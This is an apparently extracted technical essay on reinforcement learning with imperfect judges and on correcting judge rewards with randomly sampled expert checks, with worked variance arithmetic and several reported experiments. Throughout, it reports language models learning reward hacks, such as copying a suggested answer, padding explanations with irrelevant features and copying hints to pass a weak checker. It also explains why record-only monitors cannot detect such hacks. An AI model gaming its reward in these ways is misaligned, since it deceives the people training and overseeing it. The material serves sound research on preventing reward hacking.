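The first term is the update the trainer wants. The second moves the model towards outputs that the judge overrates, and its size depends on how much the model can raise the average overrating by changing what it writes. If the judge's scores are all off by the same amount, the model cannot change the average error, so the second term is zero. If the judge overrates length, the model can write longer answers. If some trick earns full marks for a worthless answer, the model can learn to use it. The corrected reward removes the second term on average in all three cases, but the amount of noise it adds varies widely between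 them.

### A constant offset

If the judge scores every output 0.2 too high, its average error is 0.2 whatever the model writes, so the gradient of that average is zero. In judge-only training, each output's baseline rises by 0.2 along with its reward, so the advantages stay the same.

A constant offset in the judge's scores leaves the corrected reward right on average but can raise its variance, because the offset is part of every residual and each check multiplies the residual by 1/p. If the residuals would otherwise average zero, an offset of d adds (1/p − 1)d² to the variance. At p = 0.05, an offset of 0.2 adds 19 × 0.04 = 0.76. For the judge that gives 0.9 or 0.1 and is right nine times in ten, this raises the variance from 1.96 to 2.72, so an equally precise update takes about 39% more outputs.

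The trainer can remove the offset by averaging the judge's errors in earlier checks and subtracting that average from every judge score. With 320 verdicts, the estimated offset for this judge would typically be wrong by about 0.017, which adds only 0.005 to the variance. A single adjustment fails if the offset differs between prompts. If the judge overrates every answer to half of the prompts by 0.2 and underrates every answer to the other half by 0.2, the mean error is zero but the extra 0.76 of variance remains. The trainer then has to estimate and subtract a separate offset for each kind of prompt.

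An experiment with an exactly computable reward shows that raising or lowering all of a judge's scores by the same amount has little effect on judge-only training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with four billion weights to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. The system used ten features of each request, such as the user's role, and a program could compute exactly which of them determined the decision. An explanation earned a high exact score if it cited those features and no others. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with each of several flawed judges and recorded the exact score during training.

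Training on the exact score raised the model's exact score from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. One flawed judge, which used a copy of the access rules with one rule missing, scored explanations 0.31 too low on average in one run and 0.38 too low in another. The trained models still reached exact scores of 0.875 and 0.840, because the judge ranked explanations almost correctly. In a corrected reward with 5% checking, an average error of 0.38 would add about 2.7 to the variance until the trainer recentred the judge.

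### A bias towards a feature such as length

Suppose a judge scores 100-word answers correctly but adds 0.1 for every additional 100 words. A 100-word answer that deserves 0.7 gets 0.7, and a 500-word answer that deserves 0.5 gets 0.9. Training on the judge's scores alone favours the longer answer by 0.2, although the shorter one deserves 0.2 more.

With the corrected reward at p = 0.05, the short answer gets 0.7 whether or not the expert checks it. The long answer gets 0.9 if unchecked and 0.9 + 20 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −7.1 if checked, which averages 0.5. The short answer again ranks higher on average, as it should, but rewards become noisier as answers get longer.

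Length is easy to measure, so the trainer can use earlier checks to estimate how the judge's error depends on length and subtract the estimated error from g. As with any adjustment to g, a poor estimate leaves some noise but does not introduce bias.

The trainer may not know which feature to adjust for. One judge in the access-control experiment checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing irrelevant features as well never lowered its score. After training, this judge's average score was 0.940 on requests the model had not trained on, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the exact score ended at 0.639. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision. The explanations had become slightly shorter in words, so a length penalty would have missed the problem. A random check by an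 expert who knew the three relevant features would have exposed it.

### A hack the model can learn to produce

A hack may begin as a rare accident that earns full marks from the judge. Suppose the judge gives an output g = 1, the expert would give it Y = 0, and the expert checks it with probability p = 0.05. Without a check, the output's reward is +1. With a check, it is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. The average reward is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which correctly equals Y.

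Suppose a batch contains fourteen such outputs. The table shows their total reward and their total advantage if the baseline is 0.5.

| Hacks checked | Probability | Total reward | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | +14 | +7 |
| 1 | 36% | −6 | −13 |
| 2 | 12% | −26 | −33 |
| 3 or more | 3% | −46 or lower | −53 or lower |

The total advantage of these outputs in the table averages −7, the same as if the expert had scored every output. But in almost half of such batches, the expert checks none of them, and the update makes the hack more likely. When a batch contains only one hack, this happens 95% of the time.

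The average training signal against the hack is weak compared with its noise. Each hack has an average advantage of −0.5, with a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4. The model has to produce 76 hacks before their expected total advantage is as large as the standard deviation of that total, and the expert will have checked only about four of them. The trainer therefore needs steps small enough that the model's behaviour changes little while several checks are collected. With large steps, a hack could become common before the expert checks one, since there is about a 5% chance that sixty hacks in a row go unchecked. The trainer also has to leave the −19 unclipped, because it offsets nineteen rewards of +1 and a smaller penalty would give the hack a positive average reward.

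### How the model moves towards the judge's errors

In judge-only training, hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, so nothing in the reward favours the correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin work out the consequences in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, for a judge that accepts or rejects. Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible outputs: a correct answer, a hack and an answer the judge rejects. Under judge-only training with exact gradients, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate:

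(share rejected) × (share of hacks − share correct)

If the shares are 50% rejected, 30% hacks and 20% correct, the rate is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = +0.05, so hacks gain on correct answers. Of the two kinds of output the judge accepts, the more common one gains faster. The corrected reward equals the expert's verdict on average. With that verdict as the reward, the rate is −(share correct) × (1 − share correct + share of hacks), or −0.22 here. It is negative for any mixture that contains some correct answers.

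Real models share weights between many outputs, so the similarity between hacks and correct answers also matters. In a simulation of this, the judge initially accepted two thirds of outputs. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted outputs at the start, the share of correct outputs rose throughout training. At 30%, that share rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

A judge's error rate can rise during training even if the judge stays the same. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the judge accepted some wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost all outputs then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. When the judge instead rejected correct answers because of their format, the model dropped that format and then learned almost as well as with a correct judge.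 Moderate random errors also delayed learning but had little effect on the final result.

Wang proves a bound on this kind of drift. Let σ be the standard deviation of the judge's error on the original model's outputs. A new model's chi-squared distance from the original is the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities over the original's outputs, minus 1. If two models are each within distance C of the original, the judge can misstate the difference in their quality by at most 2σ√C, with each model contributing up to σ√C.

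Suppose 1% of the original model's outputs are hacks with g = 1 and Y = 0, and the judge is otherwise exact, so σ is about 0.1. If training raises the share of hacks to 11%, C is about 1 and the average overrating rises by 0.1. If every output becomes a hack, C is 99 and the average overrating rises by 0.99. Both increases equal the limit σ√C. A small judge error on the original model's outputs is therefore a useful guarantee only while the trained model's outputs stay close to them.

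The corrected reward becomes noisier as the model produces more hacks. If each output has a 5% chance of an expert check (p = 0.05), hacks that the judge scores g = 1 and an expert would score Y = 0 add 0.19 to the reward's variance when they make up 1% of outputs, 3.8 at 20%, and 19 if every output is a hack. On average the correction reduces the share of hacks, so this noise should shrink over a run if the early steps go well.

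Underrating has the opposite pattern. Suppose the judge gives 0 to a kind of answer that deserves 1. Judge-only training would steer the model away from such answers, and as they became rarer, the error would have less effect on the judge's measured accuracy. The corrected reward steers the model towards them. Once 90% of outputs are of this kind, they add 17.1 to the variance. A strict judge therefore needs refitting as the model improves, even when the correction works as intended.

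In judge-only training, lenient errors seem to do more harm than harsh ones. Arunkumar and colleagues measured each judge's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and compared it with the damage the judge did in training. For the same selection error, and after allowing for training steps that gave no signal, judges that scored too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage as judges that scored too low (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). A second software implementation gave a ratio of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

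The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Training with the judge that ignored irrelevant features lowered the exact score by 0.218 in the original experiments, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs. A strict judge is not always safe either. One judge misread each feature's citation status at random 30% of the time and scored explanations too low on average. The model trained with it ended at 0.641, about as low as with the lenient judge.

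### Why some expert checks are unavoidable

Three propositions in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* show that no method of finding hacks without an expert, such as looking for sudden jumps in reward or unusual changes in the model's weights, can be guaranteed to work in general. They assume a fixed judge that either accepts or rejects each output and accepts every correct one. They also assume that the trainer can record every prompt, output, judge decision, weight and gradient, but has no other information about which accepted outputs are correct.

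The proofs compare two imagined training runs with the same initial model, prompts, judge and random numbers. In one run every accepted output is correct, and in the other some are hacks. Both models write the same first batch, the judge makes the same decisions, and the trainer makes the same update. Every later batch is then the same too, so the complete records of the two runs are identical.

According to Proposition 4.1, no monitor using only the record can detect hacks better than chance in this comparison. Any such monitor raises an alarm just as often when there are no hacks as when there are.

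Proposition 4.2 covers a trainer who knows that hacks exist and wants to identify them. It compares one labeling of outputs as correct or hacked with the reverse labeling. Any guess a monitor makes about an accepted output is right under one labeling and wrong under the other, so the monitor is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

Proposition 4.3 applies the swap to attempts to control hacking. It assumes that the initial model sometimes produces correct outputs and sometimes produces hacks. If a change to training makes hacks rarer without making correct outputs rarer, then the same change makes correct outputs rarer under the swapped assignment. So no rule based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without making correct outputs rarer.

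The common penalty for straying from the original model limits how far the hack rate can rise, but it applies to improvements too. If training has made the model more accurate than the original, the penalty pulls it back towards the original's higher error rate.

These results rule out guarantees that hold for every possible assignment. Some monitors may still work in practice, because people usually know something about the task that the record doesn't contain. Researchers found the invented policy citations in Liu and colleagues' experiment by reading the outputs, but reading an output and judging its quality amounts to an expert check.

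Wang reaches a similar conclusion for a learner with more information. The learner sees a judge score without using resources and can spend resources to learn hidden facts during a task, but only a separate verification, which also uses resources, reveals whether the task succeeded. Proposition 3 assumes two worlds in which the scores and facts look the same whatever the learner does, but any outcome that counts as a success in one world counts as a failure in the other. It also assumes that the best possible success rate, V*, is the same in both.

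A policy's success rates in the two worlds then add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it succeeds no more than half the time. Without verification, the learner can't tell which world it is in, so in at least one of them, with probability at least one half, it falls short of the best policy by V* − 1/2 or more. If V* is 0.9, that shortfall is at least 0.4. The argument doesn't apply if the free information already shows which outcomes count as success.

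In seven simulated tasks, Wang trained agents to choose between two exits using the judge's score and the hidden facts, but no verified outcomes. The agents did no better than chance, as the proposition predicts.

Each expert verdict rules out every assignment that disagrees with it. Random checks also make it unlikely that common hacks go undetected. If 5% of a model's accepted outputs are hacks, the chance that 59 random checks find none is just under 5%. If 1% are hacks, it takes 299 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

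### A correction that acts on the gradient

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* goes on to test PAC (projected audit correction), which uses expert checks to change the gradient instead of the reward. Let A be the judge's acceptance rate and H the rate of hacks. PAC moves the weights in the direction:

∇A − λ · (∇H without its component along ∇A)

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. If the judge accepts every correct output, its acceptance rate A is the rate of correct outputs plus the rate of hacks. The correction barely changes A, so when it reduces hacks, correct outputs increase by about as much. If the gradients are exact, the audits cover all hacks and λ is large enough, hacks become rarer and correct outputs more common.

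The unprojected version moves in the direction ∇A − λ∇H. At λ = 1, training on the corrected reward moves in this same direction on average. A larger λ suppresses hacks more strongly but can also suppress correct outputs, because both depend on the same weights. In a simulation with λ = 6, the unprojected version at first lowered the rates of both hacks and correct outputs, while PAC lowered the hack rate and raised the rate of correct outputs.

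The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. An answer was correct only if all twelve digits were right, but the judge checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and an incorrect beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, hacks and answers the judge would reject. It was then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 outputs. The table shows percentages on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

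| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Judge only | none | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Unprojected correction | all | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| PAC | all | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Unprojected correction | half | 99.1 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| PAC | half | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Unprojected correction | a quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
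| PAC | a quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Training on the judge's scores alone produced an almost useless model, even though the judge accepted nearly all of its outputs. When PAC audited a quarter of accepted outputs, it reached 95.2% correctness with about 72 expert checks per run.

PAC learned faster, but its projection gave no advantage by the end, when the unprojected correction had slightly higher average correctness at every audit rate. With full auditing, PAC reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% without the projection. By then, the unprojected version had lowered the acceptance rate below its starting level in four of five runs, though it later recovered.

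This is good evidence that a modest number of checks can reverse hacking, but weaker evidence about the corrected reward itself. The experiment rescaled each correction to about the length of the judge-only step. Because every accepted output had the same audit probability, the rescaling cancelled the 1/p weights, so the model never received the equivalent of a −19 reward.

The hack was also common from the start, which made it easy to catch. When 39.1% of outputs are hacks and each batch has 16 outputs, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs misses every hack in about one in five first batches. A 5% audit rate would miss every hack in nearly three out of four first batches, and those updates would have no correction.

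### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Some errors that the correction removes would have done no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses judge-only training for a single prompt, with a simple model and exact gradients. An output that scores below the model's current average generally loses probability, so it matters little whether the judge scores it slightly low or very low. If the average is 0.6 and the judge gives 0.3 to an answer that deserves 0, judge-only training still discourages the answer. The corrected reward would discourage it at the right rate, but at p = 0.05 the correction adds 19 × 0.09 = 1.71 to the variance of that answer's reward.

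Judge errors on outputs that the model almost never writes also have little effect at first. The proof covers only a limited training time, and the outputs must be exponentially rarer at the start for it to cover a longer one. The result therefore offers little protection against a rare hack in a long training run.

Underrating a mediocre output can even speed up learning. Suppose the best output deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model initially writes the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of these two outputs are 1.62 and 1.42. In the simplest version of the model, an output's log-weight (the number that sets its probability relative to the others) grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. This rate is 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one,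 so the mediocre output's log-weight grows over 17 times as fast.

The model soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, and progress stalls because it rarely produces the best one. If a judge wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the model moves directly towards the best output. The time saved can provably be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

The corrected reward removes this benefit along with the harmful errors, because its average equals the expert's score whatever the judge does. A trainer who wants mediocre outputs to score low has to tell the experts to score them low, for example by giving 0 to every answer that is not fully correct.

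Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward by training Qwen3-1.7B on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, while the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. But with some unequal pairs, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

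## Language-model training with the corrected reward

Wang's arithmetic study is the most direct test of the corrected reward on a language model. Wang built a judge with one serious flaw, used a program as the expert, and compared eight ways of training the same model.

### A judge that pays for copying

The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion weights. Each prompt asked it to work out an expression with one to three additions, subtractions or multiplications, and mentioned an answer that a classmate had suggested. The suggestion was right 30% of the time and otherwise off by 1 to 10. The judge score had two equal parts:

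g = 0.5 · (estimated chance that the answer is correct) + 0.5 · (1 if the answer matches the suggestion, otherwise 0)

The estimate came from a simple statistical model that took the original language model's internal activations as input. Wang fitted it to 4,096 of the original model's answers, after the program had marked each one right or wrong. On held-out answers, it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89% of the time.

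The copying bonus makes this otherwise fairly good judge unreliable. An answer that matches the suggestion scores at least 0.5 and any other answer scores at most 0.5, so a correct answer that the model produced without copying never scores higher than a wrong one that it copied. A model that always copied the suggestion would be right only 30% of the time.

Each run lasted 200 steps and used 25,600 answers. The baseline for each answer was the mean reward of the other seven answers to the same prompt, and training applied a mild penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour. Wang trained three models per setting, each with a different random seed, for a total of 39 runs. To make sure that verdicts on unchecked answers did not affect training, Wang flipped them and confirmed that every training signal stayed the same.

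The table shows averages over the three seeds. Wang measured accuracy on 512 held-out answers every 25 steps. The time-averaged figure covers the whole run, so it is higher for a model that learns faster. "Adaptive checking" means checking more often where earlier residuals were large. The recalibrated version also adjusts the judge's scores using earlier verdicts.

| Reward | Expert checks per run | Final accuracy | Time-averaged accuracy | Final answers matching the suggestion |
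|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 0.318 | 0.406 | 99.7% |
| Judge alone, penalty ten times stronger | 0 | 0.798 | 0.817 | 42.2% |
| **5% checked** | | | | |
| Naive substitution | 1,242 | 0.320 | 0.423 | 99.3% |
| Audit-only reward | 1,288 | 0.975 | 0.901 | 31.7% |
| Corrected reward | 1,263 | 0.965 | 0.938 | 32.2% |
| Corrected, adaptive checking | 1,305 | 0.982 | 0.942 | 32.2% |
| Corrected, adaptive and recalibrated | 1,288 | 0.981 | 0.949 | 31.4% |
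| **20% checked** | | | | |
| Naive substitution | 5,145 | 0.448 | 0.637 | 85.3% |
| Audit-only reward | 5,060 | 0.969 | 0.936 | 31.8% |
| Corrected reward | 5,141 | 0.986 | 0.953 | 31.8% |
| Corrected, adaptive checking | 5,202 | 0.980 | 0.952 | 31.7% |
| Corrected, adaptive and recalibrated | 5,224 | 0.983 | 0.958 | 31.8% |
| Expert on every answer | 25,600 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 31.5% |

A match of about 30% is what an honest model should have, since the suggestion is right that often.

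### Weighting stopped the copying, and the judge sped up learning

When the reward came from the judge alone, the average judge score rose to 0.959 while accuracy fell to just above the 30% that copying achieves. In two of the three runs, the model was most accurate at the start of training. The stronger penalty slowed the decline, but accuracy still ended below its peak of 0.847, and the model copied more than an honest one would.

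At 5% checking, naive substitution ended at 0.320 and the audit-only reward at 0.975, although they used almost the same number of verdicts. The difference comes from the weighting. Suppose the judge's estimate of correctness is the same for a copied wrong answer and an independent correct one. Naive substitution then gives the copied answer an average lead of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.425, and the order reverses only when the expert checks more than a third of the answers. The real threshold is probably lower, because the estimate partly distinguishes right from wrong answers. At 20% checking, the three naive-substitution runs varied widely around their average of 0.448, as expected near such a threshold.

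At a 5% checking rate, models trained with the four weighted rewards reached final accuracies between 0.965 and 0.982. These differences are too small to rank the methods. With 512 test answers, the standard error of a measured accuracy of 0.97 is about 0.008, and the three runs with the plain corrected reward had a standard deviation of 0.018. The audit-only reward, which has no judge for the model to exploit, did as well as the others, so the judge wasn't needed for final accuracy on this task.

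The judge made more difference to learning speed. With 5% checking, the audit-only reward's time-averaged accuracy was 0.066 lower than with full checking. The corrected reward reduced this gap to 0.029, and the recalibrated version to 0.018. This fits the variance formula, in which smaller residuals make the reward less noisy.

A constant might have done as well as this judge, however. Near the end of training, about 98% of answers were correct. If the judge's estimate for a correct answer was 0.9, an independent correct answer scored only 0.45, so its residual was 0.55. At 5% checking, the variance from the random checks would then be about 18.6 for the audit-only reward, 3.9 for the corrected reward, and only 0.4 for the corrected reward with a constant of 0.98 instead of the judge. Recalibration provides some of this benefit because it adjusts for the fact that answers with scores near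 0.45 are usually right. The experiment did not include a run with a constant, so it does not show how much the judge's ability to tell answers apart contributed.

### How far the arithmetic result carries

The check counts in the table exclude the 4,096 verdicts that Wang used to build the judge. Including them, the corrected reward at 5% needed 5,359 verdicts and had a time-averaged accuracy of 0.938, while the audit-only reward at 20% needed 5,060 and reached 0.936. The plain corrected reward therefore saved no expert work in a single run. The recalibrated version did slightly better, reaching 0.949 with 5,384 verdicts. If a trainer used the same judge in ten runs, building it would add about 410 verdicts per run, and the corrected reward would need a third as many verdicts as the audit-only reward for the same learning speed. A ready-made judge would require no setup verdicts.

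Wang reports no significance tests for these runs. The gap between 0.32 and 0.97 is large enough to establish with three seeds, but the evidence on speed is weaker. All three recalibrated runs at 5% had a higher time-averaged accuracy (0.946 to 0.951) than all three audit-only runs (0.894 to 0.906). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a complete separation in that direction one time in twenty. Wang had predicted before the full set of runs that the audit-only reward would learn more slowly, which makes luck a somewhat less likely explanation.

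The exploit was also easy to correct. The suggested answer was in every prompt, so the model could copy it from the first training step, and any check of a copied wrong answer revealed the problem. A trick that first appears in one output in a thousand would go unchecked for much longer. Recalibration had a further advantage here because it grouped outputs partly by judge score, which separated copied answers from independent work almost perfectly. Outputs that exploit an ordinary judge could fall into the same group as good answers.

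The program that stood in for the expert was exact, answered immediately and never skipped an item. Human verdicts on essays or medical advice would be less consistent and sometimes wrong. The model was small, its answers were at most 160 tokens long, and it already solved about four fifths of the problems before training. The study therefore shows that the correction works in a real fine-tuning run when its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about how often they would hold with human experts.

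Wang also used the saved models to test an application that needs fewer resources, choosing the best of the nine versions from each run. Choosing by judge score gave a model that was on average 12.9 percentage points less accurate than the best version. With 64 checks divided among the nine, the shortfall was 6.8 points for audit-only estimates and 2.8 points for corrected ones. With 1,024 checks, the shortfalls were 0.7 and 0.8 points. At every budget, concentrating the checks on the leading candidates did slightly worse than dividing them equally, contrary to Wang's prediction.

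### Tasks on which an unbiased reward taught almost nothing

In three other sets of experiments, the corrected reward mostly failed, and checking every answer failed too. The version with a language model used the same small Qwen model, which read a log of 16 sensor readings, each positive or negative, and answered yes or no. The right answer depended on one, two or three hidden events. Each event had one reading that predicted it correctly 90% of the time, and the other readings were irrelevant. The model had to discover which readings mattered. With two events, the right answer depended on whether their signs matched, and with three, on the sign of their product.

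The judge in these experiments was a part of the network trained on earlier verdicts to predict the next one. Wang compared the corrected reward with a version called DORL, which also uses labels on the hidden events to train another part of the network to predict each event from the readings. An event label cost a tenth as much as a verdict. The runs with event labels used verdicts on 10% of answers and event labels on 25% of the logs. In the runs without event labels, the same money went entirely to verdicts, which covered 15% of answers when there were two hidden events and 17.5% when there were three.

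Wang repeated the comparison with different relevant readings. In the table, a case counts as solved if the model's success rate came within 0.05 of the best possible.

| Hidden events | Best possible success rate | Every answer checked | Corrected reward | Corrected reward with event labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
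| 3 | 0.76 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With two or three events, most models trained without event labels still did about as well as guessing at the end, with a success rate near 50%. The reward was correct on average, but it gave the model no way to make partial progress. Suppose readings A and B matter and the right answer is yes when they agree. A model that relies on only one of them is still right half the time. The success rate improves only when the model combines the two, so training has nothing to reinforce until that happens by chance. A label on the first event, by contrast, is directly correlated with A.

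The verdicts contained enough information to identify the right combination of readings. In a separate experiment, Wang ran a program that tested every possible combination against the verdicts. With 16 readings and three events, it typically needed 932 verdicts to identify the right one with 95% confidence. The language model with full checking received 153,600 verdicts and learned nothing useful from them. The program had an advantage because it was built to look for the right kind of rule. Even so, such a program needs much more data to learn from outcomes alone as the number of events grows. In the hardest setting, with 32 less reliable readings and four events, it needed 87 times as much data as it did when learning from event labels.

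The language model did better with event labels even when the corrected reward could use more verdicts. Wang raised the price of an event label until it equalled that of a verdict, which let the corrected reward check 85% of answers for the same total cost. With three events, the version with event labels had a success rate about 0.16 to 0.21 higher across the range of prices. Event labels also did better, by 0.11 and 0.15, in a check on three cases with a model three times as large.

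The same pattern appeared in a simulated corridor, where a smaller network received the readings one at a time and had to remember them. In four tasks with two or more events, neither the corrected reward nor full checking, at about five to six times the cost, solved any of the ten cases. Training on four times as many episodes solved one case in ten with two events and none with three. Wang then removed reinforcement learning and trained the network to predict labels. With two or three events, it solved all 20 cases from event labels and none from verdicts. This network didn't use the corrected reward, so noise from the random checks can't be the main cause of the failure.

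Event labels have limits too. When the simulated agent also had to walk around a room to find the readings, it solved five of ten cases in each of two tasks with event labels added, compared with two and six with the corrected reward alone. The differences were not significant. When the language model could accept a penalty to inspect one event before answering, event labels raised the number of solved cases from none to seven in ten with two events, but only to one in ten with three. Event labels also can't replace verdicts, since the agents that did no better than chance in Wang's seven tasks without verified outcomes had such labels.

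In the one-event row of the table, the corrected reward did much better than full checking even though it was noisier. This is likely because the part of the network that predicts verdicts shares weights with the rest of the model, so training it can teach the model which reading matters. Results with two other rewards support this explanation. Using the predicted verdict as the whole reward solved four of five cases, while learning from the checked answers without a predictor solved none. A judge inside the model can therefore help in a way that the variance formula doesn't describe.

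Rules based on a product of signs are an extreme case. Many real tasks also require several conditions to hold together, as when a software patch has to meet every requirement, but the model gets some reward for each improvement. If three conditions each hold half the time, independently, the patch succeeds one time in eight, and guaranteeing one condition raises this to one in four. Still, the corrected reward can at best match full expert scoring, so it fails wherever full scoring would be too weak a signal. A trainer can test for this by having the expert check everything in a small run. If the model doesn't learn, spending the budget on verdicts about intermediate steps is likely to help more than a better judge.

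### Human experts and language-model judges

No published study seems to report training a language model with a reward corrected by human experts' checks on a random sample of its new outputs. Li and colleagues' experiments on number puzzles and the digit-replacement experiments in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* used programs as both judge and expert, and Wang's experiments used a program as the expert. Frankel and colleagues' prediction-powered training method comes close, but they frame the problem as supplementing scarce true labels with plentiful labels from a language model, rather than sending random outputs from each new batch to an expert.

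*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) starts from a language-model judge and a small number of trusted labels, for instance from expert review. Its method, envelope sampling, uses the labels to recalibrate the judge before training, and the model then learns from the recalibrated judge alone. The original model rarely produces the outputs on which the judge is badly wrong, so labelling its typical outputs misses these errors. Envelope sampling instead selects outputs to label that limit how much worse the trained model could be than the best achievable one, assuming that the judge's errors stay within a certain average size. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, recalibrating with these outputs reduced hacking, while recalibrating with the original model's outputs did not.

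This approach lets human experts finish their work before training starts, but it gives up the main protection of the corrected reward. If the model learns a trick during training that the labelled outputs did not include, no later check corrects the judge's scores.

*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) uses a close relative of the corrected reward to train recommendation systems rather than language models. In its example, a shop wants to increase purchases but learns about them late or only for some customers, while it always sees clicks and viewing time. The method predicts the purchase from the customer, the product and these secondary signals. It then uses known purchases to correct the prediction, as expert verdicts correct a judge, and applies further weights because an older system chose the products.

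The researchers prove that the resulting policy gradient is unbiased if the older system had some chance of showing every product and those probabilities are correct. According to their variance theorem, the gain depends on how much better the secondary signals predict purchases than the customer and product alone do. The method outperformed existing ones on synthetic and real data. The researchers also found that giving the secondary signals some weight of their own can help even when only purchases matter, because this can reduce noise enough to outweigh the bias it adds.

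That trade is good only if the secondary signal mostly points the right way, so it would be a bad trade with Wang's copying judge. Applying only half the correction would halve the standard deviation of the noise from random checks. But it would also cut the average lead of an independent correct answer over a copied wrong one from 1 to 0.25, if the judge's estimate of correctness were the same for both.

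## How group normalisation and clipping change the correction

Trainers often rescale or cap rewards before using them. If this shrinks a reward of −19 by a larger factor than a reward of +1, the rare, large corrections no longer balance the judge's frequent errors, and part of the judge's bias returns.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, rescales the rewards within each prompt's group of K outputs:

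Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of output i and rᵢ is its reward. The group's rewards have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

### Subtracting the group's mean

The mean r̄ includes the output's own reward, which the baselines in earlier examples left out. This changes only the scale. In the arithmetic runs, Wang used the mean reward of the other seven outputs as the baseline. With eight outputs, rᵢ − r̄ is seven eighths of the difference between rᵢ and that baseline.

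Li and colleagues prove their Lemma 1 for advantages that subtract the mean without dividing by σ. Their judge is a weak test that gives every output it accepts the same reward, a. If the expert checks hack i with probability pᵢ, and a caught hack receives cᵢ, the hack's average reward is a + pᵢ(cᵢ − a). Each advantage is a sum of the group's rewards with fixed multipliers, so the average update depends on the checks only through pᵢ(cᵢ − a).

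In the number puzzles described earlier, from the Countdown-Code environment, checking every accepted output lowers a hack's average reward by 2, from 1.2 to the target of −0.8. With the corrected reward, the 28% of hacks that the expert catches get −5.94, which is 7.14 less than 1.2, so the average also falls by 2 (0.28 × 7.14). Giving the same 28% a reward of −0.8 without weighting lowers the average by only 0.56, to 0.64, which is still more than the 0.2 for an honest failure.

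Under Lemma 1, the expert can also check all the accepted outputs in a group together. If each output is as likely to be checked as before, the average update stays the same and only its noise changes.

Dividing by a number that doesn't depend on the checks is also safe. The number could be a constant, or the standard deviation of the judge's scores with a minimum in case all the scores are equal. Weighting outputs by their length is safe for the same reason.

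Some trainers already leave out the division by σ. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) trains coding agents this way, following a 2025 variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. It also discards groups in which every output succeeds or every output fails, since all their advantages are zero. A trainer who combines such a filter with random checks should apply it after the checks. If eight outputs all pass the judge, their advantages under the judge alone are zero, but four of them may be hacks, and discarding the group early would mean they could not be checked.

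### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standard deviation σ is computed from the corrected rewards, so a large correction also increases the σ it is divided by. Li and colleagues work through an example with a Countdown-Code group of four hacks and four honest failures. Before any check, the hacks have a normalised advantage of +0.94 and the failures have −0.94. If the expert catches one hack, its reward falls to −5.94, but its advantage falls only to −2.42. The advantage of the other three hacks falls to +0.59, and that of the failures rises to +0.17.

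The researchers measure the overall effect by adding up the hacks' advantages and dividing by the number of outputs in the group. The result is called the push here. If it is positive, the advantages favour hacks on balance. The table shows the push for each number of hacks the expert might catch when p = 0.28.

| Hacks caught | Probability | Push with mean subtracted | Push after also dividing by σ |
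|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.016 |
| Every accepted output checked | | −0.25 | −0.468 |
| No checks | | +0.25 | +0.468 |

Without the division, each additional catch lowers the push by 0.45, and the average push exactly matches that of a full audit. With the division, even catching all four hacks lowers the push only to −0.47, while the push in an unchecked group is +0.47. Unchecked groups, or groups where the expert finds nothing, are much more common, so the average push is slightly above zero.

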